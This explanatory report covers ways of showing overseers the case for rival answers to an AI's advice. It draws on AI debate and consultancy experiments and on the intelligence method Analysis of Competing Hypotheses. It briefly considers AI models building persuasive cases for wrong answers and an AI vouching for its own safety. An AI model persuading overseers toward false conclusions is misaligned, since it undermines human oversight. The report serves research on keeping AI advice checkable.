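# Presenting competing hypotheses to people who oversee AI advice

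## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Presenting competing hypotheses is a way of laying out an AI system's advice so that the person who must act on it sees evidence or arguments for more than one answer. Normally the AI gives a single answer and argues for it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Under the proposal, the person also sees the case for one or more rival answers, in the hope that they will catch more of the AI's mistakes. The idea draws on older work in intelligence analysis and the psychology of judgment, and AI researchers have tried several versions of it since 2018.

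In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked freelance workers which of two sentences in Lojban, a constructed language, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ by one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. The workers saw an answer from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, which broke the English sentence into parts, translated *klaku* as "crying" and *krixa* as "screaming", and chose the first sentence. The reasoning is tidy, but a reviewer who knows no Lojban cannot tell whether those translations are real or made up. The researchers had told the workers only that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

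The screen could instead show the case for *klaku* beside the best case the model can make for *krixa*, perhaps that the English "cry" covers crying out as well as weeping, and that mourners do both. The reviewer still knows no Lojban, but can now see that the answer depends entirely on what the two verbs mean. Before, the reviewer had only a vague doubt about the AI; now they have a question that a dictionary could settle.

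In this report, an *overseer* is the person who must decide whether to accept, reject or correct an AI's advice. Much of the research on this subject concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Some of that work is about producing feedback for training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

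Two biases make that decision go wrong in a predictable direction. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect signs that it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* is broader: people seek out or give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, whatever the source of the belief. The two can work in sequence, when an overseer assumes that the machine is probably right and then interprets everything that follows in light of that assumption. Expertise in evaluation may not prevent this, because, as Recchia and colleagues observe, a trained judge may well presume that the model is highly competent, since otherwise no one would pay to have it evaluated.

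The result is *over-reliance*, going along with the AI when it is wrong. The opposite error is *under-reliance*, departing from the AI when it is right. Any format that makes people more suspicious of the AI tends to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so it is worth using only if it makes them suspicious mostly of wrong answers.

### Four formats

Researchers have presented rival answers in four main ways. These formats differ in how much work the overseer has to do and in whether the overseer learns which answer the AI prefers. The second difference matters because both biases depend on the overseer knowing the AI's preference.

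The oldest format is a table with items of evidence in the rows and hypotheses in the columns. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an intelligence technique, the analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH was not designed around an AI adviser, so its original form has no machine preference to show or hide. If an AI filled in the ratings, it would not need to name a favourite, but any reader could work one out from the table.

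A second format gives pros and cons for each option and leaves out the recommendation. This is the core of Evaluative AI, which *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes for the design of decision aids. In the paper's mock-up, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses. The tool highlights three of them as likely, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way.

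Here the AI's preference is hidden, but not completely, because cutting seven diagnoses to three already gives the doctor some information about it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version for house prices, in which people saw the evidence for a low, a medium and a high price but never the model's prediction. When the three options are equally common to begin with, the model predicts the one with the greatest total weight of evidence, so a patient overseer could get close to the prediction by adding up the evidence for each.

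Another format presents two opposed one-off arguments. It builds on *consultancy*, an experimental baseline in which one AI argues to a judge for one answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed the judge two such cases together and called this double consultancy. Neither advocate sees what the other has written, so any comparing is up to the judge. The same model argues both sides on instruction, so its own preference stays hidden. Recchia and colleagues used a looser variant in another of their experiments. People first read an argument for each answer and then chatted freely with the model, and they could click a button to ask it the original question directly and learn which answer it preferred.

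The last format, debate, adds replies. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI agents see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making statements before a human judge picks the winner. Later experiments generally assign the two sides opposite answers. In one exchange from Arnesen and colleagues, the question was why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. The judge could not read the story, only the passages that the debaters quoted. One debater said the family were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets, and quoted a character's plan to have many children there. The other said they wanted money, and quoted the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. In the second round, the first debater dismissed the grandfather's remark as a personal grievance, and the second pointed out that wanting more babies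 is not evidence of a mission. If each side had argued only once, the judge would have had to think of both objections alone.

Debate usually hides the AI's preference because the experimenter assigns the sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied "open debate", where one debater defends the answer the model itself would have given and the other must oppose it. The judge still wasn't told which debater was defending the model's answer, because the researchers took ordinary debates and worked out afterwards which side had matched it.

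But hiding the AI's preference on the screen may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues worry about "implicit consultancy", in which an overseer who knows what the AI would claim, or thinks they can guess it, starts the exercise with that belief already in mind. Suppose the question is whether a powerful AI is safe to deploy, and the AI has said that it is. Anyone judging that debate will have little doubt about which side the AI takes.

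### What has to be true for it to help

Whatever the format, the proposal depends on three conditions, and it fails if any one of them does.

The proposal can help only if the overseer would otherwise fixate on the AI's answer. Miller blames poor decisions largely on fixation, which is searching for support for one hypothesis without considering the others, and he thinks giving people a recommendation probably causes it. If that diagnosis is right, presenting the case for a rival hypothesis interrupts the search at a useful moment. But people accept wrong answers for other reasons too. A reviewer who doesn't know Lojban may consider both sentences fairly and still not know which is right. An expert who habitually ignores the AI has the opposite problem, which a display designed to reduce the AI's influence wouldn't solve.

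The rival case must also contain information that separates the true answer from the false one. The term for this is *diagnostic evidence*: evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Le and colleagues use a standard measure of it, the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*,

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not-*h*) ].

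A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In a made-up example, 60% of lesions of one kind bleed, compared with 20% of all others. Bleeding is three times as probable under the first diagnosis, so it supports that diagnosis. If 30% of both groups itch, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so itching doesn't help distinguish between the diagnoses, even if it looks like strong evidence in a list of symptoms.

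The weight of evidence adjusts a starting point called the *base rate*, which is how common each hypothesis is before anyone considers the evidence of the particular case. An AI adviser's record also provides a base rate. If the AI is right three times in four, an overseer who knows nothing else should begin at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of its answer. If a rival case contains evidence that is twice as probable if the AI is wrong as if it is right, the odds fall to 3 to 2, and the AI's answer is still 60% likely. The evidence has to be more than three times as probable before the overseer should switch. A fluent argument for the other side that contains no evidence should not change the odds. If it moves the overseer to 50–50, it has done harm, because the overseer has discounted the AI's good record without learning anything new about the case.

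The central worry about asking a language model to argue both sides is that it can produce a plausible case for nearly anything. The proposal therefore needs the true side to have some advantage. For debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped competition would provide one. Each debater gains by exposing what the other got wrong or left out, so if both play as well as possible, the winning strategy for each might be to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. They presented this as a hope to be tested in each setting. One-off arguments lack this competitive pressure, so the useful information has to come from whatever the second advocate happens to bring up.

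Finally, the overseer has to be able to weigh what they see. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, gave overseers a tool that checks whether a passage quoted by a debater occurs in the source, though not whether it supports the debater's point. Overseers can also make logical errors. When choosing between two answers, they may treat a flaw in the argument for one as proof of the other, even though both arguments may be bad. Recchia and colleagues thought this mistake likely enough to warn participants about it and then quiz them on it.

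Weighing evidence also takes effort that people may decline to make. Miller concedes that people who skim past recommendations and explanations may not attend to evidence either. He answers that they will have more control over what they look at, and that people naturally decide by weighing options one by one. This argument about motivation needs testing. He also limits his claim to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought, which excludes work such as clearing hundreds of routine alerts a day.

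### How to tell whether it worked

The obvious measure is the share of decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that this was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. On its own, it can fail to show whether overseers are doing their job.

If an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right, an overseer who accepts every answer makes 75 correct decisions. Another overseer rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers but also 15 of the 75 right ones, which gives 15 plus 60, or 75, correct decisions. Their totals are identical, although the second overseer caught most of the AI's errors and the first caught none. The more informative studies therefore report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance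 also separate these cases. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer accepts, which is 100% for the first overseer and 40% for the second. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that the overseer rejects, which is 0% for the first and 20% for the second.

With more than two options, the measures can differ slightly. Someone who rejects a wrong prediction of "low" for a house price may choose "medium" when the truth is "high", avoiding over-reliance but still making a mistake. Definitions also vary. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that divide by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Using these formulas requires the person to answer before seeing the advice, and the resulting percentages are not comparable with the ones above.

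Many experiments also ask overseers for a probability instead of just an answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this lets judges report low confidence when a debate is confusing or impossible to decide, rather than pretend to be sure. These probabilities are useful only if the overseer has good *calibration*, meaning that the answers they call 80% likely turn out right about 80% of the time.

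The *Brier score* puts confidence and correctness into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out true, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better:

- 80% on the right answer costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- 80% on the wrong answer costs (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

An overseer who admits ignorance by answering 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a confident mistake scores much worse. But an overseer can get a good score without reading any of the evidence. If they know that the AI is right 75% of the time and put 75% on its answer to every question, they will be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of about 0.19.

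Each of these numbers also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the conclusion. In ordinary consultancy the experimenter makes the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so an overseer who always accepts its answer will be right only half the time, and a rival format can easily do better. In *open consultancy* the AI chooses which answer to defend. An overseer who always defers to it then scores as well as the AI does, which is hard to beat if the AI is good. Open consultancy is also much closer to the position of the reviewer with the Lojban sentence.

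## How does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work?

The table of evidence against hypotheses, the oldest of the four formats, grew out of a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. From the mid-1960s, CIA officers argued for a decade over whether he was genuine or whether the KGB had sent him to deceive them. The answer mattered because Nosenko claimed to know whether the Soviets had a mole inside the CIA and whether they had played any part in the assassination of President Kennedy. Richards Heuer, then a CIA operations officer, read the main internal papers on the case. A former colleague recounts in the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer at first found a thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, and then found the rebuttal even more persuasive.

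Heuer wondered how two opposed arguments, each apparently based on evidence, could both be so convincing. He decided that they were like lawyers' briefs, each using only the evidence that suited its conclusion. That might be acceptable in court, but he thought it much too weak for intelligence work. His remedy was to have the analyst go through all the evidence and ask how each item bears on every hypothesis. His experience is relevant to the other formats too, since a judge in double consultancy also reads two one-sided cases and has to choose between them.

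Heuer moved to the analytic side of the CIA in 1975 and later helped teach a course there on detecting deception. Soon after the first course, a graduate used the approach to show that Libya had tricked American analysts into believing that an accidental fire had damaged its chemical weapons programme. Heuer set out the full procedure in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

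Structured analytic techniques such as ACH were largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. A 2004 US law then required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar changes (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*). ACH is still the most commonly used of these techniques, according to *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), an article in the CIA's own journal.

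### The eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. They tend not to notice that the same evidence would fit other answers equally well. Comparing several hypotheses at once would prevent this, but few people can hold that many in their heads, so ACH puts the comparison on paper:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally with a group of people who see the problem differently. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop one only if there is positive evidence against it.
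2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along the rows, asking how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the table. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
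5. Work down the columns and draw a tentative conclusion, trying to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, and the one furthest from what people do naturally. He illustrated it by asking whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his made-up table, a public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help choose between the hypotheses. It is consistent with all of them, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are useful evidence because they are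 more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

In 1999 Heuer let analysts mark the cells however they liked, with pluses and minuses or with letters. Mandel and colleagues describe a version with a five-point scale, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" through 0 for "neutral or not applicable" to +2 for "highly consistent". To score a hypothesis, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. The analyst then treats the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero as the most likely.

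Analysts can also adjust the score for the credibility of the evidence. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report that an inconsistent item normally counts 1 point against a hypothesis and a highly inconsistent item counts 2. Low credibility reduces these weights to 0.7 and 1.4, and high credibility raises them to 1.4 and 2.8, so a highly inconsistent item with low credibility counts as much as an inconsistent item with high credibility.

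Adding only the negative ratings can give strange results. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} on five items of evidence, and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH ranks B as more likely, even though four of the five items fit A very well and little of the evidence supports B. If the positive ratings counted too, A would score 6 and B would score 0.

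Heuer's chapter justifies the rule on the grounds that it is easy to compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single item that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. That is a good reason to ignore support that all the hypotheses share. But in this example the rule also discards the first four items, which help to tell A and B apart because they fit A much better.

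### A worked case

Mandel and colleagues invented a question with known probabilities for an experiment with British analysts, because real intelligence questions rarely have them. A man captured in the fictional region of Zuma belongs to one of four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. A truth serum guarantees that his answers are accurate. The analyst learns 12 of his characteristics and how common each one is in each tribe.

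The percentages in the table show how probable each fact is if the man belongs to that tribe. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and he does not, so the figure is 10%. The numbers in brackets are illustrative ACH ratings, not the researchers' own. The rating is −1 where the probability is 25%, −2 where it is 10%, and nothing otherwise.

| Fact about the man | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
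|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) |
| Employed | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| Does not practise a religion | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% | 90% |
| Not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) | 50% |
| Not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) |
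| Not of high social status | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) |
| No political affiliation | 25% (−1) | 75% | 25% (−1) | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **ACH score** | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| **Bayes' rule, equal base rates** | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| **Bayes' rule, actual base rates** | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

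Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence. Here it means multiplying together the 12 percentages in a tribe's column and the tribe's base rate. For the Conda, the 12 percentages multiply to about 8.5 in a million, and the base rate of 30% reduces that to about 2.6 in a million. Adding the results for all four tribes gives about 5.6 in a million. The Conda account for 46% of that total, more than any other tribe, so the man is most likely a Conda.

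The calculation assumes that the facts are independent within each tribe. For example, learning that a Conda man is employed wouldn't help you estimate his age.

The base rates make a large difference. If the four tribes were equally common, the man would most likely be an Acanda, at 36%, with Conda close behind at 33%. The evidence slightly favours Acanda over Conda, but Zuma has six Conda for every Acanda, which easily outweighs it.

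Scored this way, ACH gives every tribe the same score, −7, although the man is more than five times as likely to be a Conda as an Acanda. Comparing the Acanda with the Bango shows why. Their percentages in the first ten rows multiply to the same figure, so only the last two rows, on clothing and skin, separate them. The fact in each of those rows has a probability of 75% for an Acanda and 50% for a Bango. Neither figure is low enough to count as inconsistent, so the ratings don't reflect the difference.

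Other scoring rules give other results. If a probability of 40% also earns a −1, the Dengo drop to −9 and come last, although Bayes' rule puts them second. If the analyst keeps that change and also counts support, with +1 for 60% or 75% and +2 for 90%, the Conda correctly come first with 0, but the Acanda, the least likely tribe, come second with −2. The Bango and Dengo have −4 each.

Deleting evidence changes the ranking too. Being employed and not having high status both count against every tribe, so an analyst working through the fourth step might well decide that they don't help. Under the original rule, removing them leaves the Conda and Dengo tied at −3 and the other two at −5. But the deleted facts were useful, because each is two and a half times as probable for an Acanda or a Bango as for a Conda or a Dengo. The right two tribes come out on top only because deleting those facts happens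 to make up for the missing base rates.

### Objections to the method

Looking only at evidence against a hypothesis is not necessarily a mistake, although critics often complain, fairly, that ACH ignores supporting evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's running score by the probability of each item of evidence if that hypothesis is true. A probability can't be more than 100%, so each item either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Evidence favours a hypothesis by lowering its score less than the others'. When the base rates are equal, Bayes' rule therefore also picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

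Bayes' rule has a much finer scale than ACH. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition and shows what the penalties should be. If a probability of 10% costs a hypothesis 2 points, 25% should cost about 1.2, 50% about 0.6 and 75% about 0.25. With these penalties, the Acanda score −10.07, the Conda −10.14, the Bango −10.77 and the Dengo −10.84, which is the correct order for equal base rates. ACH rounds the smaller penalties to zero. Mandel and colleagues also criticise this coarseness, since only three values (0, −1 and −2) can affect the total.

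Heuer called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than other evidence. He also suggested that in some cases analysts write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. They would then need only the base rates to apply Bayes' rule.

Without that refinement, it isn't clear what "consistent" means. As Mandel and colleagues point out, an analyst could take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. The first two can be very different. For example, only 10% of the Dengo have jobs, so by the first meaning a job looks inconsistent with being a Dengo. But the tribe is so large that about a third of employed people in Zuma are Dengo.

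Even analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three who all think that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. Each of them gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how serious a conflict has to be before it deserves a −2:

- The first analyst gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A as more likely.
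- The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, for a total of −5, and has a tie.
- The third gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B as more likely.

(The paper states the first and third verdicts the wrong way round, but the sums are clear.)

Organisations also differ over the rules. Dhami and colleagues describe a British defence intelligence handbook that tells analysts to score each item of evidence from 0 to 4 by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Supporting evidence does count under that rule, so two analysts could both believe they were using ACH and rank the same hypotheses differently.

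The eight steps don't include a check of base rates. An analyst could add them as another row, since Heuer defined evidence broadly enough to include anything that affects the judgment. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more common than others to begin with. Similarly, a table that left out an AI adviser's good record would wrongly treat its answer and the rival answers as equally likely at the outset.

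ACH also has no step for checking whether two items of evidence are connected. If two reports repeat the same rumour, each gets its own row and the rumour counts twice. The Bayesian calculation for the four tribes has the same weakness, because it assumes independence. Among the Bango, 75% speak Zebin and 25% speak Zimban, but these figures alone can't show how many speak both. It could be a quarter of the tribe, if all the Zimban speakers also speak Zebin. It could also be none, if every Bango speaks exactly one of the two, and then the captured man, who speaks both, can't be a Bango. Assuming independence gives 19%, and ACH gives a single −1.

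Another objection concerns the philosophy behind the method. Heuer took from science the principle of trying to disprove hypotheses, and later advocates linked ACH to Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a theory but never prove one. Mandel and colleagues reply that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence questions are usually about one particular situation, and a single piece of evidence rarely settles them.

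Niemoczynski adds that a hypothesis may survive only because nobody has found the evidence against it, and that ACH may reject a true hypothesis because the expected evidence is missing. The article's example is a secret Indian nuclear test, which might leave no visible trace. Heuer also used India to make almost the same point. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, American intelligence had reported no sign that any were coming soon. Heuer advised asking whether an analyst could realistically expect to see evidence if India were hiding its preparations. Analysts who follow this advice still face the danger Niemoczynski describes, but they have some protection against it.

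Niemoczynski's alternative is to rate how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, and choose the hypothesis with the highest total. This method does count supporting evidence, but "fit" is no better defined than "consistency", and the method still omits base rates.

### The case for using it anyway

Most of these objections apply to ACH as a way of calculating probabilities, which is not mainly how Heuer presented it. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he wrote, and he told analysts who disagreed with the result to identify what was missing from the table and add it. He thought filling in the table had already been useful if it made them notice something they would otherwise have missed.

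On this view, the analysis is still useful despite the tie at −7, because the analyst has had to consider what each fact implies about all four tribes. Heuer saw this as a main advantage of the method, because people otherwise spend most of their time on the hypothesis they already favour. The table also leaves a record, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the cell they would have rated differently. That could make disagreements easier to resolve, although Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that ACH helps groups in this way.

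This defence has some merit, particularly for an overseer who tends to fixate on one answer. But the analyst still needs a way to get from a full table to a conclusion, and the only scoring rule the method supplies can rank the hypotheses wrongly even when every rating is reasonable. Heuer also said that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of their first answer and give more weight to the alternatives, which he thought might well reflect the true uncertainty. He may be right, but if the first answer was correct and well supported, the extra doubt leaves them less confident than they should be.

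The method's supporters have also claimed benefits beyond wider attention and better records. Heuer wrote that ACH "increases the odds of getting the right answer", though he accepted that no procedure could guarantee one. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb, but Mandel and colleagues note that the handbook cited no evidence for this.

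## Did the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

In the most direct test of such claims, researchers gave the four-tribe problem from Zuma to 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The analysts who used ACH did no better than the others.

The analysts had worked in intelligence for 14 months on average. The researchers chose half of them at random to take a half-day ACH course and then work on the problem using the method's eight steps. The other half took the course after working on the problem. They could use any approach they liked, but their instructions asked them to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives.

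Two papers cover this one trial. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities and ratings that the analysts gave at the end, and Dhami and colleagues analysed the analysts' written working.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
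| Left two or more tribes tied | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst wrote down enough for the researchers to score.

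The error in the first row is the average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the figure from Bayes' rule. Someone who gives the Conda 60%, when the right figure is 46%, is off by 14 points. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from ACH being 2 points better to ACH being 11 points worse. That makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't establish that ACH does harm. Mandel and colleagues go a little further than their data when they conclude that ACH can make assessments worse.

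Neither group did well. Only about a third of the analysts picked the right tribe, and guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. An analyst who gave every tribe 25% would have been off by just 13.5 points on average, or by 9.5 if they had ignored all 12 facts about the man and used only the base rates. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

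### Why better ratings didn't produce better answers

ACH did improve one thing, the analysts' judgment of how useful each fact was. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated how useful each of the 12 facts was for working out the man's tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with probability gain, which measures how much learning a fact improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The ACH group's ratings followed this measure more closely, with an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the other group. The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

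Oddly, analysts in the ACH group who were good at judging usefulness made about as much error in their probabilities as those who were bad at it. In the other group, the better judges of usefulness also gave more accurate probabilities.

Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this result and say someone should try to replicate it. Their tentative explanation is that ACH makes analysts work along the rows of the table, comparing one fact at a time with every tribe. That is a good way to notice which facts distinguish the tribes. But to judge how likely a tribe is, the analyst has to combine all the ratings in its column, and ACH's only rule for doing so is a crude one, adding up the negative ratings.

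Another possible explanation involves the base rates. An analyst who handled all 12 facts perfectly but forgot how rare the Acanda are would have wrongly picked that tribe and been off by 14.5 points on average, slightly worse than giving every tribe 25%. So on this problem, skill with the evidence helps only people who also use the base rates. About half of the untrained analysts used them, but only 3 of the 25 analysts did so with ACH, which has no step for base rates.

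The written working also shows that only 5 of the 25 people in the ACH group followed their training and counted only the evidence against each tribe. Another 19 combined the evidence for and against, and one counted only the evidence for. The trial therefore arguably tested ACH as people use it, rather than as Heuer designed it. Following the method more closely would probably not have helped much, because the official scoring rule easily produces ties on this problem. It may also be hard to get analysts to use ACH as designed. Dhami and colleagues mention earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted using it even after training and repeated instructions.

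The extra steps seem to have given the analysts more chances to be inconsistent. Only one of the 25 in the ACH group applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Nine of the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached a conclusion that fitted that reasoning. Consistent scoring may matter for accuracy, but only five analysts managed it, which is too few to settle the question. Four of those five chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the other 29.

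The untrained analysts also showed less confirmation bias than the method's supporters assume. All 25 considered all four tribes, and 16 drew a table of hypotheses and evidence without being told to. Only 4 of the 20 whose method the researchers could identify relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

The captured man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should total 100%. The totals averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. For example, an analyst might give the Conda 60%, the Dengo 50%, the Bango 35% and the Acanda 30%, which totals 175%.

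Psychologists have a theory that predicts this. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* in 1994. It holds that when people judge how likely a hypothesis is, they compare how strong the case for it seems with how strong the case for its alternative seems. If *s* is the felt strength of a case, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(not-H)].

This causes no trouble when there are only two hypotheses. Each is the other's alternative, so the two fractions have the same denominator and add up to 1.

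When people judge one of four hypotheses, they compare it with a vague bundle of the other three, which seems weaker than the three would if considered separately. Suppose the case for each tribe has a strength of 1. The case for "some other tribe" should have a strength of 3, but perhaps it feels like only 1.5. People then give each tribe a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

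This is the *unpacking effect*, in which people give the separate parts of a possibility more total probability than the whole. In earlier experiments by Mandel, students' probabilities for a terrorist attack by al-Qaeda and for one by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their probability for any terrorist attack.

The British analysts' other answers fit the theory. Two of the tribes were hostile and two were friendly, and the researchers also asked how likely the man was to be hostile and how likely he was to be friendly. Those two probabilities added up to 98% without ACH and 95% with it. The analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100% only when they had to consider the tribes one by one.

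Mandel and colleagues doubt that the analysts meant their answers as relative scores, even though ACH is mainly a method for ranking hypotheses. They point out that each question had its own scale from "impossible" to "absolutely certain", and that the four questions came one after another, which normally makes people more coherent. The analysts' answers for friendly and hostile also added up to nearly 100%, which suggests that they understood the scale.

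The higher total with ACH may be due to chance, but it could plausibly arise because people using the method consider each hypothesis separately and the method includes no step for checking the total. The same could happen to an overseer who reads a separate case for each of several answers and finds every case fairly convincing.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Incoherent probabilities are easy to repair afterwards. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, total 120%, so the correction takes 5 points off each. The correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead cut it to 13.

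The correction also removed almost all of the difference between the groups, leaving about 1 point. The ACH group's larger error came mostly from giving every tribe too much probability, rather than from judging less well which tribes were likely.

Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below their original error. Averaging just three analysts' answers was enough to get most of the gain.

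The 61% improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because Mandel and colleagues got a comparable improvement by running the same procedure on random numbers. Averaging enough random answers gives each of the four tribes about 25%, which is never very far from the truth on this problem. Using the base rates as the answer is about as accurate as correcting and averaging the answers of 50 trained professionals. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that averaging brought out something the analysts knew. Averages from larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking.

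These corrections were tested on one problem with one set of right answers, so we can't tell how well they would work elsewhere. But Mandel and colleagues cite a related success with real strategic forecasts. Intelligence analysts had been too cautious, and moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias.

### An unsolved explosion

The most encouraging result for ACH comes from an experiment on bias, not accuracy. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company to investigate the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The three hypotheses were that a crewman rammed the bags of powder in too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain hid a device among the bags.

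Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, including technical details and conflicting experts. After each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses. Half learned about ACH from a tutorial and filled in a table as they read, rating each item against each hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2. The others rated the evidence only at the end. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, while the later rounds included evidence against them. They judged friction to be the best hypothesis overall.

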